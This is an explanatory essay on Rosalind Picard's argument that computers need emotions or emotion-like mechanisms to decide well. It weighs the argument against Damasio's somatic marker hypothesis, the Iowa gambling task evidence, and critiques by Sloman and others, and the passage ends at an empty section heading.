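# Rosalind Picard's argument that intelligent machines need emotion

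## What does Picard claim, and where does the claim come from?

Rosalind Picard is an American engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. She argued that computers would need emotions, or something that serves the same function, to make good decisions. She made this argument in a 1995 technical report and a 1997 book, both titled *Affective Computing*, which became the name of a research field. Much of that field deals with machines that recognise and respond to human emotion, which is separate from her bolder argument about decisions.

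Picard came to emotion through engineering rather than psychology. She joined the MIT faculty in 1991 and worked on computer vision and video retrieval. As Picard recalled in *Affective Computing* (2010), a memoir of the field's beginnings, she kept running into two problems. Nobody knew how to make a vision system pick out what would interest a person, or how to give a computer anything like motivation or a sense of shifting priorities. Programs could approximate these abilities in cases their programmers had foreseen, but failed on anything new. A book by the neurologist Richard Cytowic then led her to the limbic system, a group of brain structures below the cortex that scientists link to memory, attention and emotion. She was up for tenure and did not want to be associated with emotion. A journal rejected the 1995 report, and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine.

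In *Affective Computing* (1997), Picard defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". She explained in First Monday's *FM Interviews* (1998) that she chose "affective" over "emotional" partly because "emotional" suggests irrational behaviour. She also wanted a word broad enough to include attention and interest, which some theorists count as affective but not as emotions.

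Much of her argument also depends on valence, which is how good or bad something is to an agent, and salience, which is how strongly something draws an agent's attention. Felt emotion is the conscious experience of an emotion, as distinct from its functions and outward signs. An emotion-like mechanism is a process in a machine that serves some of the functions emotion serves in people, such as marking an option as bad, whether or not the machine feels anything.

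### Four claims

It is easy to run together four different claims here:

- Emotion is essential to human reasoning.
- Computers that deal with people must recognise and express emotion.
- Computers need emotions or emotion-like mechanisms to decide well. This is the necessity claim.
- Computers need felt emotion.

According to the publisher's blurb for Picard's *Affective Computing*, computers must be able to "recognize, understand, even to have and express emotions" if they are to be genuinely intelligent and interact naturally with us.

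Picard asserts without reservation that human reasoning depends on emotion. Her main evidence is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients whose frontal-lobe damage left them with too little emotion and disastrous judgement. She also cites evidence about perception. Cytowic studied synesthesia, a condition in which people may feel shapes as they taste food, and found that activity fell in the cortex and rose in the limbic system. Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues removed the auditory cortex from rats, and the rats still learned to fear a tone that came with a shock. People who hear an ambiguous word tend to spell it to suit their mood, so a sad listener is more likely to write "banned" than "band". These findings suggest that perception and emotion share mechanisms and that mood influences what people perceive. They don't show that perception would fail without emotion, so Picard's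 claim that emotion is essential rests mostly on Damasio's patients.

She is just as firm that computers dealing with people must recognise and express emotion, and she supports this with the Turing test, in which a person converses in text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Picard points out that the tester can describe a tragic accident, or talk with passion about a poem, and that a human partner would respond with emotion. To pass, a machine therefore has to detect the emotion in the words and produce a fitting reply.

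That seems right, but it only supports the claim that a machine needs to recognize and display emotion. A program could pass the test with no emotional process guiding its own decisions. Picard also grants that the test cannot prove that a machine, or a person, thinks.

Her other support for this claim comes from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford, who reran classic experiments on social behaviour with a computer in place of one of the people. People who had been taught by a computer rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Even computer science students, who know that computers have no emotions, behaved in such ways.

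Picard does not claim in any of these texts that a machine must feel anything. In a footnote to the 1995 report *Affective Computing*, she explained that she spoke of computers "having emotions" only as a description. For example, one might label as "frustration" the state of a computer that has received too much conflicting information. She added, "I doubt electronic computers will have feelings". In the 1997 book she kept "have" in quotation marks. In *Affective computing* (2003), she repeated the doubt and gave the example of the Macintosh, which for years had displayed a smile at startup, which few people would mistake for a feeling.

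She wavered at least once, when asked in *First Monday* whether a computer could have a religion. She answered that a computer with emotions might come to feel that its beliefs were true. Even there, she was guessing about what machines could have, and she did not say what they need.

### From "may require" to "will have to"

Her wording moves most on the necessity claim. Near the start of the 1995 report Picard told readers that she was not proposing to build "emotional computers". Later she drew up a table of four cases by crossing two abilities, perceiving a user's emotion and expressing emotion:

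| | Cannot express emotion | Can express emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot perceive emotion | Most computers of 1995 | A computer with a natural voice or a smiling face |
| Can perceive emotion | A computer tutor that notices frustration and slows down | A computer that does both |

Picard excluded machines that act on their own emotions from the table, because the ethical and philosophical implications went beyond her essay. She also stressed that a computer can both read and show emotion without being driven by it.

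Picard still makes the necessity claim in her closing summary. She reasons that people make bad decisions with too little emotion, just as they do with too much, and concludes that building computers that make intelligent decisions "may require building computers that 'have emotions'".

Two years later, Picard dropped the "may". She wrote in the book's introduction that computers that are to be truly effective at making decisions "will have to have emotions or emotion-like mechanisms" working together with their rules. This turns a possibility into a requirement, but the addition of "emotion-like mechanisms" makes the requirement easier to meet, because a machine can satisfy it without feeling anything, so long as some process in it does the right job. The requirement also applies only to truly effective decision-making, and Picard accepts that systems of rules have useful applications.

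She was less careful in her chapter for *HAL's Legacy*, a collection about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. There she wrote that emotion "appears to be a necessary component of intelligent, friendly computers like HAL" (quoted in Durham, 1998, *A HAL of a way to take the chip off Marvin's cold shoulder*). This combines intelligence and friendliness, which are different achievements, and the case for emotion is different for each.

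She also changed her view of Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In 1995 she used him as an example of a machine that recognises emotion in others but has none itself, and she did not object to his competence. In 1998 she told *First Monday* that he is misleading, because he still functions rationally with his emotion chip turned off. Her objection assumes that what holds for human brains also holds for androids, and in 2003 she conceded that this may not be so.

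### The argument of 1997

Picard does not number her steps, but the reasoning in the book's introduction comes to this:

1. Logic cannot tell a reasoner which of the countless conclusions that follow from a set of premises are sensible to draw, and nobody has time to search every possibility in a day-to-day decision.
2. Healthy people manage because emotion gives options valence and salience. A bad feeling about an option nudges them away from it and shortens the search.
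3. Patients with too little emotion can score average or better on intelligence tests and still search endlessly or repeat disastrous choices.
4. AI systems built from rules resemble these patients. They hold a great deal of knowledge and cannot attach judgements of value and salience to important decisions.
5. So computers that are to decide well will need emotions or emotion-like mechanisms alongside their rules.

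Picard relies on the psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Eldar Shafir for the limits of logic. Her account of how feelings shorten a search comes from Damasio's hypothesis of somatic markers, which are bodily signals learned from past outcomes. Picard herself added the comparison with AI. She had in mind expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a huge set of rules, and she found them "not too unlike" a patient known as Elliot, who could get lost in weighing one appointment time against another. In 1995 she had made a similar comparison with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which obey three laws that can conflict. She thought a robot caught in such a conflict would be handicapped in much the same way as Damasio's patients.

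Elliot and the expert systems failed in similar ways, but that doesn't show that they failed for the same reason. Elliot lost one thing from a mind that otherwise tested as normal. A typical expert system lacked much besides valence, including common sense and any way to learn from a bad result, so its poor decisions don't point to a single missing part. Picard's conclusion also requires the unstated premise that only emotion, or something enough like it to deserve the name, can supply judgements of value and salience.

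### Simon and Minsky

On the first page of the book's introduction, Picard credits Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and later a Nobel laureate, as a forerunner. Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) answered the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking is tied to feelings and serves many motives at once, while computer programs showed neither trait. Simon began with a processor that can do only a few things at a time and works down a hierarchy of goals. For example, to walk to the 1400 block, it walks one block, crosses the intersection, checks the number and repeats.

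Such a system can serve several goals without anything like emotion. It can queue them, or test each possible action against several criteria at once. It can drop a goal when the result is good enough, time runs out, or every method has failed. But it handles urgent goals badly, because a new goal has to wait for the current one to finish. The wait does little harm if the new goal is to eat lunch, but a lot if it is to dodge a thrown stone.

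Simon therefore added an interrupt system with two requirements. Some processing must run almost continuously alongside the main task to detect urgent conditions, and it must be able to set that task aside and start another. He listed three kinds of trigger: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and associations in memory that arouse anxiety. In his simple rule for bodily needs, each drive rises with the hours of deprivation and interrupts the current activity when it passes a threshold.

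Simon argued that much of what people call emotional behaviour is this system at work. The interruption may set off bodily arousal, which produces the feeling, but he largely left the feeling out of his theory. A programmer can implement emotion in this sense. Simon noted that EPAM, an existing computer model of rote learning, could already interrupt its memorising to attend to a new syllable.

His stated subject, though, was human behaviour and "not the capabilities of computers". He wrote that a general theory of thinking must include emotion because emotion strongly influences how people actually think. Picard cites that sentence at the start of a book about machines, and so applies it more widely than he did. His reasoning does extend to machines, but only to those with several goals, limited capacity and surroundings that change without warning, so a program that proves theorems overnight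 does not need an interrupt.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, gave the question its best-known form. In *16.1 Emotion*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that the real question is "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions", rather than the usual one of whether an intelligent machine could have emotions. He had just described a tired researcher who stays awake by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve the same problem. In Minsky's terms, a part of the mind called Work uses Anger to hold down Sleep, and he saw this as no less rational than using a stick to reach something.

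Minsky's remark comes in a passage about conflicting goals. He argued that any goal that lasts long enough will conflict with others, so a long project needs some defence against competing goals, and that these conflicts are likely to produce what we call emotional reactions. He suspected that machines able to alter their own abilities would need "all sorts of complex checks and balances". He also observed that "machinelike" has two opposite senses, caring about nothing and being implacably committed to one cause, and that each suggests some stupidity.

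Minsky proposed treating emotions as varieties of thought, not as feelings added to it, with each the work of a different specialised machine in the brain. These machines have little to do with one another in infancy and later learn to exploit one another. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006) he developed this into the idea that an emotional state is a way of thinking that arises when the brain switches some of its resources on and others off. While writing that book he told Edge, an online magazine, that feelings have only a "fictitious apparent simplicity", and that the way forward was to describe mental architectures in more detail. If emotions are ways of thinking, that largely settles his famous question, because a machine without any would be stuck with one way of thinking even when it was working badly.

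Picard knew *The Society of Mind* by 1995 and later called Minsky a friend, but his question about intelligence without emotion appears neither in the report nor in the introduction to the 1997 book. The line she quotes from him in the report is about facial expressions, which he thought affect the person making them as much as the person who sees them. The omission of his question fits the way she argues. Simon and Minsky derive the need for emotion from competing goals and, in Simon's case, from shortage of time, without using evidence from brain-damaged patients. Picard gives that reasoning one sentence, on the demands that a complex and unpredictable world makes on a system with finite resources, and bases her case about decisions on Damasio's patients.

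## What does the evidence from patients with brain damage show?

Elliot, the patient Picard compared with expert systems, was the chief accountant of a home-building firm and had a wife and two children. When he was 35, surgeons treating a brain tumour removed the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes, on both sides of his brain. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, retells what happened next from the 1985 case report by Damasio and Paul Eslinger. Elliot ignored his relatives' warnings, put all his money into a partnership with a man of doubtful reputation, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him. He remarried a month after the divorce, against advice, and divorced again two years later.

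His test results showed none of this. He scored normally or well above average on intelligence and memory, talked knowledgeably about complex financial matters, and gave sensible answers to social and moral problems. But at home he needed two hours to get ready for work. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing seating plans, menus and management, and he refused to throw away five broken television sets. Picard adds that when he deliberated at length over an appointment time, he apparently felt none of the embarrassment that would make most people pick one. She writes that patients like him may keep putting money into a bad investment until they have none left.

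### How a somatic marker works

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) explains that he reached his theory by elimination. Patients with ventromedial damage had normal intelligence, memory, language and attention, but they showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. He could find no other deficit that would explain their decisions, so he reasoned that the loss of emotion played an important part. The inference is sensible, but it assumes that the tests had detected every other deficit. The injury could also have impaired emotion and decision-making separately.

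Suppose a man loses his savings to a charming business partner. His distress includes physical changes in his heart, gut, muscles and hormones. According to the theory, his ventromedial prefrontal cortex then records a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. Other parts of the cortex store the facts of the case. The brain doesn't need to store the bodily state itself, because it can recreate it.

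Years later, another charming man proposes a partnership. The facts of the earlier case come to mind, and at about the same time the stored link activates structures such as the amygdala, which recreate something like the old bodily state. The somatosensory cortex, which maps the condition of the body, registers the change. Damasio calls this route the "body loop". He also proposes a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain puts the somatosensory cortex directly into the pattern a bodily change would have produced, without changing the body. He suspects people may use the shortcut more often than the full loop.

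By either route, the state marks the new partnership as bad. The feeling works as an alarm if the man notices it, and can still bias his thinking if he doesn't, perhaps through chemical messengers such as dopamine. He then rejects the option quickly. In this theory, markers narrow the options to a number that a person can compare by reasoning about their benefits and drawbacks. Damasio argues that without markers, the options look almost equally good, and the person has to work through them all by logic, which is slow and may ignore past experience. He describes random and impulsive choices as a related pattern.

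Colombetti objects that the somatic marker hypothesis is two theories. The first is that people need somatic markers to prefer anything, which predicts that patients will be indecisive. The second is that people need markers to take long-term consequences into account, which predicts that patients will choose rashly. Elliot did both, and Picard cites both his endless search and his repeated bad decisions, but evidence for one theory isn't automatically evidence for the other.

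### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group first checked whether the patients had lost the bodily responses that the theory requires. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats and roughly indicates arousal. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to a loud noise, but unlike healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, they did not respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes.

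Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues then designed the Iowa gambling task to reproduce the patients' everyday trouble in the laboratory. The player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know that.

| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
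|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five losses of $150 to $350, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One loss of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five losses of $25 to $75, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One loss of $250 | +$250 |

In the first study, from 1994, the group compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all four decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Damasio argued that players have to sense which decks are risky because they cannot calculate the risk exactly. His group asked people with superior memory and intelligence to keep track aloud, and even they could not give the net result for each deck.

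*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports the skin conductance of seven patients with prefrontal damage during the game. Healthy players began to respond in the few seconds before they drew from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. The patients responded normally after they lost money, but showed no response before they drew.

A year later, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) reported the most famous result, on whether players' knowledge or their bodily signals came first. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and understood the game by about card 80. Their skin responses to the bad decks, and their preference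 for the good ones, began before the hunch. Some healthy players chose well without ever understanding the game, while several patients came to understand it and still chose badly. The researchers concluded that without unconscious biases, "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

### What the players knew

Open questions like these can miss a lot, because people may not mention ideas they aren't sure of. *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) therefore repeated the game with 40 healthy students. Half answered the original questions, and their results resembled those of 1997. The other 20 had to rate every deck, name the one they would choose if they could draw from only one, and estimate each deck's average result, usual win, and frequency and size of losses.

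When first questioned, after 20 cards, most of these players could already identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the two exceptions that early luck could not explain, one player drew more or less at random and the other explained her choice correctly in words. Overall, players knew the better decks more reliably than they chose them. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 study's evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically significant.

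Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). They accepted that the more probing questions had revealed considerable knowledge, but said that their theory had never depended on participants' ignorance. They claimed that an emotional signal helps people act on what they know, whether or not they are aware of the signal. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the skin response, patients who knew which decks were bad showed no response.

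Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury might cut knowledge off from both behaviour and the bodily response. The missing response would then be a second symptom, not the cause of the bad choices. Neither side's experiments rule out the other's account. But if healthy players can win by keeping a rough tally, their success at this game doesn't show that they need emotion to decide well. The patients are therefore the important evidence, because they had the knowledge and still lost.

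### Why the patients lose

One explanation is the order of the cards. In the original game the bad decks, A and B, look good at first, and deck B doesn't bring a loss until about the ninth card. Players therefore learn to prefer these decks and then have to unlearn that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that patients with ventromedial damage could learn a simple rule normally but had trouble when the experimenters reversed it. In a second study, published in 2005, they changed only the order of the cards within each deck of the gambling task, so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Maia and McClelland report that the patients then did about as well as healthy players.

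The patients' success at the rearranged game is probably the most damaging result for Damasio's reading of the task. The rearranged game has the same wins and losses as the original and is just as uncertain, so if the patients needed somatic markers to learn which decks were bad, they should have failed again.

Bechara and colleagues answered that dropping a habit requires a stop signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. That may be true, but a failure to stop is not evidence that a missing emotion caused it. Their better argument was that some patients handle reversals well and may still fail the gambling task. Later evidence gives this some support. In *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, the patients as a group did not differ significantly from the comparison groups on a task with reversals, but two of them completed only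 one reversal each, while the other patients averaged 4.7. Trouble with reversals may explain why only some patients lose on the gambling task.

Failing the game isn't specific evidence of an emotional deficit either. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area further up and to the side that supports working memory, also do badly. Bechara and colleagues agree, and say these patients fail for different reasons.

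The group originally described the ventromedial patients as blind to the future, drawn to the $100 wins and unable to take later losses into account. Colombetti shows that the game cannot test this. A player who cares only about the next card, and judges it by past cards, would also start with A and B and then switch to C and D once the losses mounted. So the task gives no evidence for the version of the theory in which markers make people farsighted. It gives little evidence for the other version, because the patients plainly do have preferences, although they prefer the wrong decks.

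### Does the body need to take part?

In the original game the bad decks also involve larger sums, so a strong skin response might only mean that the player expects a big win or loss. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by giving the larger sums to the good decks. Players still learned to choose the good decks, but their skin responses were higher before they chose from those decks. Damasio's group suggested that the response had marked bad options in the first game and good options in the second. If so, a person would need some further signal to know whether to take an option or avoid it.

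Other researchers have studied people whose brains get less information from their bodies, and Colombetti cites two of these studies. Patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control functions such as sweating and blood pressure, did better at the gambling task than healthy people. Patients with spinal cord injuries did about as well as healthy people. These results count against the idea that good choices depend on feedback from the whole body, but neither group had lost all of that feedback. Damasio can also always appeal to the as-if loop, which needs no change in the body. Colombetti complains that this makes the general theory almost impossible to disprove, because if one bodily signal turns out not to matter, another signal or a simulated one might.

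More recent work has not settled the matter. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Simonovic and colleagues, which found that skin responses before a choice had a small to moderate influence on performance. But they argue that many of the studies were wrong to average each player's skin responses over the whole game and then compare players with one another. People who pay attention tend to have more skin responses and may also play better, so average skin responses could correlate with performance even if no response guided a choice.

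The theory predicts that a skin response before a particular draw will influence that draw if it is unusually strong for that player. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues propose a statistical model that separates this effect from the differences between players. In *Go for broke*, Russo (2017) had used a related method on a version of the game in which players tried to lose money, which reversed the good and bad decks. Players learned to lose as well as to win, but their skin responses did not consistently predict which decks they drew from.

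Current reviews disagree about the theory. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* still presents the 1997 result as some of the strongest evidence for it, which is hard to justify after Maia and McClelland's work. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the theory as a weakened form of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, which held that emotional feelings come from changes in the body. On Damasio's account, the brain has already evaluated a reward or punishment before the body responds, so it isn't obvious why the brain should need the body to send that evaluation back. According to Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues, even the theory's supporters regard the evidence for the body loop as its weakest point.

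### Perception and the limbic system

Picard's evidence about perception comes from research on synesthesia and experiments on rats, not from patients with brain damage. Cytowic had expected to explain synesthesia by activity in the parietal lobe, where touch, vision and hearing come together, but his scans suggested, to his surprise, that the explanation lay below the cortex. LeDoux traced his rats' fear of a tone to nerve fibres that run directly from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, to the amygdala. Damage to the structures that process sound before it reaches the cortex stopped the rats from learning the fear. Picard describes this as a fast, rough route that makes a person jump away from a looming object, while a slower route through the cortex allows the person to recognise the object as a beach ball.

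We can learn little from this about decisions like Elliot's. LeDoux found that the fast route could handle simple tones, while more complex sounds required the cortex. Damasio makes the same distinction in his own theory, in which a startling noise can trigger a bodily response without the cortex but a complicated social situation cannot. That fits his patients, who jumped at noises but did not react to disturbing pictures.

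Picard ties both findings to the limbic system. She illustrates this with Paul MacLean's "triune brain", which places the limbic system between a reptilian core and the neocortex, though she warns that the divisions are not so neat. Neuroscientists still use the term "limbic system", but few now accept MacLean's picture. Brains did not evolve by adding new layers on top of old ones, and the limbic structures don't form a single system for emotion. The hippocampus, for example, mainly serves memory and navigation. LeDoux himself became a prominent critic of the limbic system concept. These criticisms affect Damasio's theory less than Picard's summary of it, because two of the areas the theory relies on most, the ventromedial prefrontal and somatosensory cortices, are parts of the cortex.

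### Emotion and good decisions in people

There is good evidence that ventromedial damage can ruin a person's practical decisions while leaving their measured intelligence intact, and that many of these patients respond weakly to things that would disturb other people. The weak responses plausibly contribute to the bad decisions, but experiments haven't established this, and the region has other functions that could matter just as much. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with ventromedial damage chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards. They were less willing than both comparison groups to work for someone else's benefit, and less sensitive overall to how much effort a reward required. A change like that could damage a career or a marriage even if the person's gut feelings about particular options were intact.

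Picard goes further when she writes that even the most rational thinking requires the parts of the brain that handle emotion. Damasio's patients are poor evidence for that, because they solve standard logical problems normally. They also still react emotionally when they lose money, so they cannot show how someone with no emotion would decide. Patients with damage to the amygdala are a little closer to that case, because they lack even the skin responses to wins and losses. Like Damasio's patients, they choose badly in the gambling task, but Colombetti points out that they can still make choices.

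Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients with ventromedial damage decide better than healthy people on certain tasks, so less emotion does not always mean worse decisions. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* gives a possible example from a study of 23 people with damage in various parts of the brain. Most people stick with a chosen goal for longer than they should, but the patients with ventromedial damage did this less.

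## Does it follow that machines need emotion?

Damasio's patients lost emotion and judgement together, and many readers concluded that good judgement depends on emotion. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, thinks this inference is a plain logical mistake. He had written about emotion in machines since 1981 and reviewed Picard's book for *AI Magazine* in 1999.

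### The battery and the horn

Sloman, in *Damasio's Error*, compares the argument with one about a car:

| | The brain | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Frontal-lobe damage impairs emotion. | Battery damage silences the horn. |
| Premise | Frontal-lobe damage impairs intelligence. | Battery damage stops the car from starting. |
| Conclusion | So intelligence requires emotion. | So starting the car requires a working horn. |

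A car's horn and starter both need the battery, but neither needs the other, so a car with a broken horn still starts. In the same way, an injury could impair both emotion and judgement by destroying something they both rely on, even if judgement doesn't need emotion. Sloman says he had made this criticism since 1998 and almost nobody noticed, which he attributes to wishful thinking among people who feel that reason is overrated. Susan Blackmore, who had summarised Damasio's theory in a 2003 book on consciousness without objecting to the argument, later told Sloman she agreed that it was fallacious.

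Fellows and Farah's work with the rearranged decks suggests that a brain injury might impair someone's decisions by damaging their ability to drop an old preference, whatever else it does to their emotions.

But Sloman's comparison leaves out the somatic marker, the mechanism by which Damasio thinks emotion improves a choice. If that mechanism works as Damasio describes, emotion is more like the starter motor than the horn. Sloman accepts that the conclusion could be true and that Damasio's theory could in principle support it, but he doubts that the theory does, for two reasons.

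One objection is that bodily signals cannot account for many human emotions. A person can admire someone's courage while being jealous of his wealth, and it is hard to see how a signal about the body could carry that much content. Grief and ambition can also last for years while bodily states come and go. This is a fair objection to a general theory of emotion, but it does little to weaken a theory of decisions, because somatic markers could guide people's choices even if jealousy and grief need a different explanation.

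His other, more important reason is that Damasio assumes choices depend on emotion, especially when motives conflict, which Sloman thinks is obviously untrue. He says people learn principles and preferences and can apply them calmly, even coldly. He appeals to his own experience and says he will not argue the point.

Feeling calm while thinking is weak evidence that emotion is not involved. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, an IBM Research report, write that "emotionless cognition only appears to happen". Much of both emotion and thinking goes on outside awareness, so a person who feels calm may still be influenced by emotion, as Damasio's theory allows. But this argument makes the theory harder to test, because a decision that feels calm no longer counts against it.

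Better evidence for Damasio's mechanism would repair the argument about people, but it would still tell us little about machines. As *Books : reviews* (2001) points out, emotions that helped a computer decide would not have to be related to any particular human emotion. If they were unlike any human emotion, it would be unclear why we should call them emotions.

### What counts as an emotion?

In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) argues that whether it is empty or false to say intelligence requires emotion depends on what "emotion" means. If the word covers every goal and preference, then an intelligent agent obviously needs emotions, because without preferences it would have no basis for choosing between options. Sloman credits this point to Hume and says it needs no empirical evidence. If the word means a state in which one part of the mind disrupts another, as it often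 does when we call someone "emotional", then intelligence does not require it, and such states can get in the way of sensible decisions.

Ordinary usage does not settle which meaning is right. Sloman's earlier paper *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001) gives examples. People disagree about whether surprise is an emotion or only means that an expectation turned out to be wrong, which can happen while doing mathematics. Some think pain is obviously an emotion, while others find it obvious that a pin-prick can hurt without making anyone emotional. People can also contradict themselves by saying that love is an emotion and that they love their family, but denying that they are in an emotional state.

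Picard's phrase "emotion-like mechanisms" avoids the dilemma because it can refer to something more specific than a preference and less dramatic than panic. A chess program that worked through every possible line of play before moving would have a goal and rank some outcomes above others, but it would have no mechanism for marking a move as bad before examining the consequences. Picard's argument implies that an agent with many options and little time needs such a mechanism. This claim is substantive and probably true of most agents in a complicated world.

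But the claim now has much less to do with emotion. AI programs had used rules of thumb to shorten their searches since the 1950s, and few people called those rules emotions. Sloman would prefer to put such things in a broader category called "affect", which also includes desires, attitudes and moods. He thinks a standing preference for saving effort is too different from the fear caused by a stampeding herd for both to be called emotions.

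One of Picard's own examples, from 2003, shows how hard it is to distinguish an emotion from an ordinary control mechanism. Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the MIT Media Lab, was developing a controller for an expensive robot that could move in 61 independent ways, some of which could damage it. She wanted to give the robot internal warnings that would steer it away from harmful movements, so that its puppeteers would not have to watch for them constantly. Picard compares these warnings to emotions, though she adds that they cover only a small part of what an emotion system does. Another engineer might agree with her on every detail of how the robot worked but call the warnings a safety cut-out.

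Alvarado and colleagues think it is too early to worry about definitions. Psychologists usually start by tying a term to something they can observe and measure, then make its meaning more exact as they learn more. Sloman partly agrees, citing "force" and "mass", which physicists understood better as their theories improved. But anyone who claims that emotion is *necessary* has to be clearer about what it is than a psychologist who is studying it, because we can't look for an intelligent machine without emotion until we know what the machine would have to lack.

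### Emotion as a side effect

Sloman's view is easy to confuse with Picard's because he also believes that intelligent robots could have emotions. He and Monica Croucher set it out in a 1981 paper, *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*, which drew heavily on Simon's work.

They had in mind a robot with limited resources in surroundings that change quickly. Like Simon's system, it needs a fast process that can interrupt or change its slower work. To be fast, this process has to be fairly simple, so it reacts to patterns but cannot reason about what they mean. Sloman later called such mechanisms "alarms", and he regards some of the disturbances they produce as emotions.

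On this view, anyone who builds such a robot makes emotional states possible, whether or not those states are useful. Similarly, a petrol engine makes noise because of how it works, but the noise does not move the car. Sloman complains that many readers took the 1981 paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions. In his review of Picard's book, he wrote instead, in a line quoted by Alvarado and colleagues, that "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions".

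Sloman sorts emotions by the kind of mind they need. A startled animal needs only a fast reactive system, which many species have. To be apprehensive about a risky plan, an agent must be able to think about events that have not happened. Infatuation and humiliation also need a system that monitors and directs the agent's own thoughts and can partly lose control of them. His example of humiliation is someone famous pointing out a person's silly mistake during a large public lecture.

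The two views would lead engineers to build different things. Picard's 1997 argument suggests that a machine will decide badly until someone gives it emotions or a substitute. Sloman's suggests that engineers should build alarms and ways of managing attention, and then perhaps find ways to control the resulting emotions. He does not think a program has an emotion just because it contains a variable called "angry" that switches on under certain conditions. He calls such models shallow but does not object to them as entertainment or teaching tools. He uses one himself, in which simulated robots can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy.

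### The case for building emotion in

Alvarado and colleagues wrote their report partly to dispute the idea that emotion is a side effect. They admire Sloman's design for a human-like mind but suspect that it will not work unless emotion has a more active role. They also say he denies that emotion has any direct causal role in thought or behaviour. That seems to overstate his position, since an emotional state in his sense interrupts or alters other processes. They really disagree with him about whether engineers should build a mechanism specifically to produce such states.

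The argument from IBM starts from the premise that no designer can foresee every conflict between the parts of a complex system and write a rule for each one. A general mechanism that rates things as good or bad, and raises or lowers the system's arousal, could coordinate all the parts even in situations nobody had planned for. It could also let the system learn what matters from experience, so the designer would not have to specify it in advance.

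The IBM team was building a program called Joshua Blue along these lines. It stores knowledge as a network of linked concepts. The program gives each concept a positive or negative value when it forms the concept, and adjusts that value when the concept becomes active again. An overall value works like a mood, and concepts that match it become active more easily. This should reproduce people's tendency, found by psychologists, to recall memories that suit their mood. Arousal affects which concepts get attention and how widely attention spreads.

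The designers gave Joshua Blue only two motives, to avoid pain and to seek pleasure. They left out deductive logic because newborn babies do not have it, and hoped that common sense, language and planning would develop through experience. The report contains no test of whether those abilities appeared, and no comparison with a version of the program that lacked valence and arousal. Without that comparison, Joshua Blue can't show that emotion is necessary, or even helpful.

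The report also cites psychological evidence, such as the finding that a good mood can help people solve problems. This makes it hard to believe that emotion only occasionally interrupts human thought, but, like Picard's evidence about perception, it shows that emotion has an influence without showing that it is necessary. Alvarado and colleagues also observe that the only complete intelligent systems working at the time were living organisms, so departing from biology was risky. That was a sensible reason in 2002 to start with biology, but it could not rule out other designs.

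In their conclusion, they concede much of Sloman's argument. They say he is right to ask why emotion is necessary at all when a designer has already specified what the system should respond to and how. Emotion is essential, they write, "if a system is to learn as humans do". This claim is narrower than Picard's, and it leaves open whether a machine could learn well in some other way.

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa made a more ambitious case in 2017. He argued that engineers should build emotion into every part of a robot's architecture, instead of adding it as a separate component, because emotion and cognition are so thoroughly integrated in the brain. This challenges the horn analogy, since a mechanic can remove a car's horn and leave the starter motor in place. If the brain has no separate emotional part, nobody can take emotion out of a person and leave the rest of the mind as it was.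 But that would be a fact about how brains are organised, and engineers do not have to organise robots the same way.

### Picard's reply to Sloman

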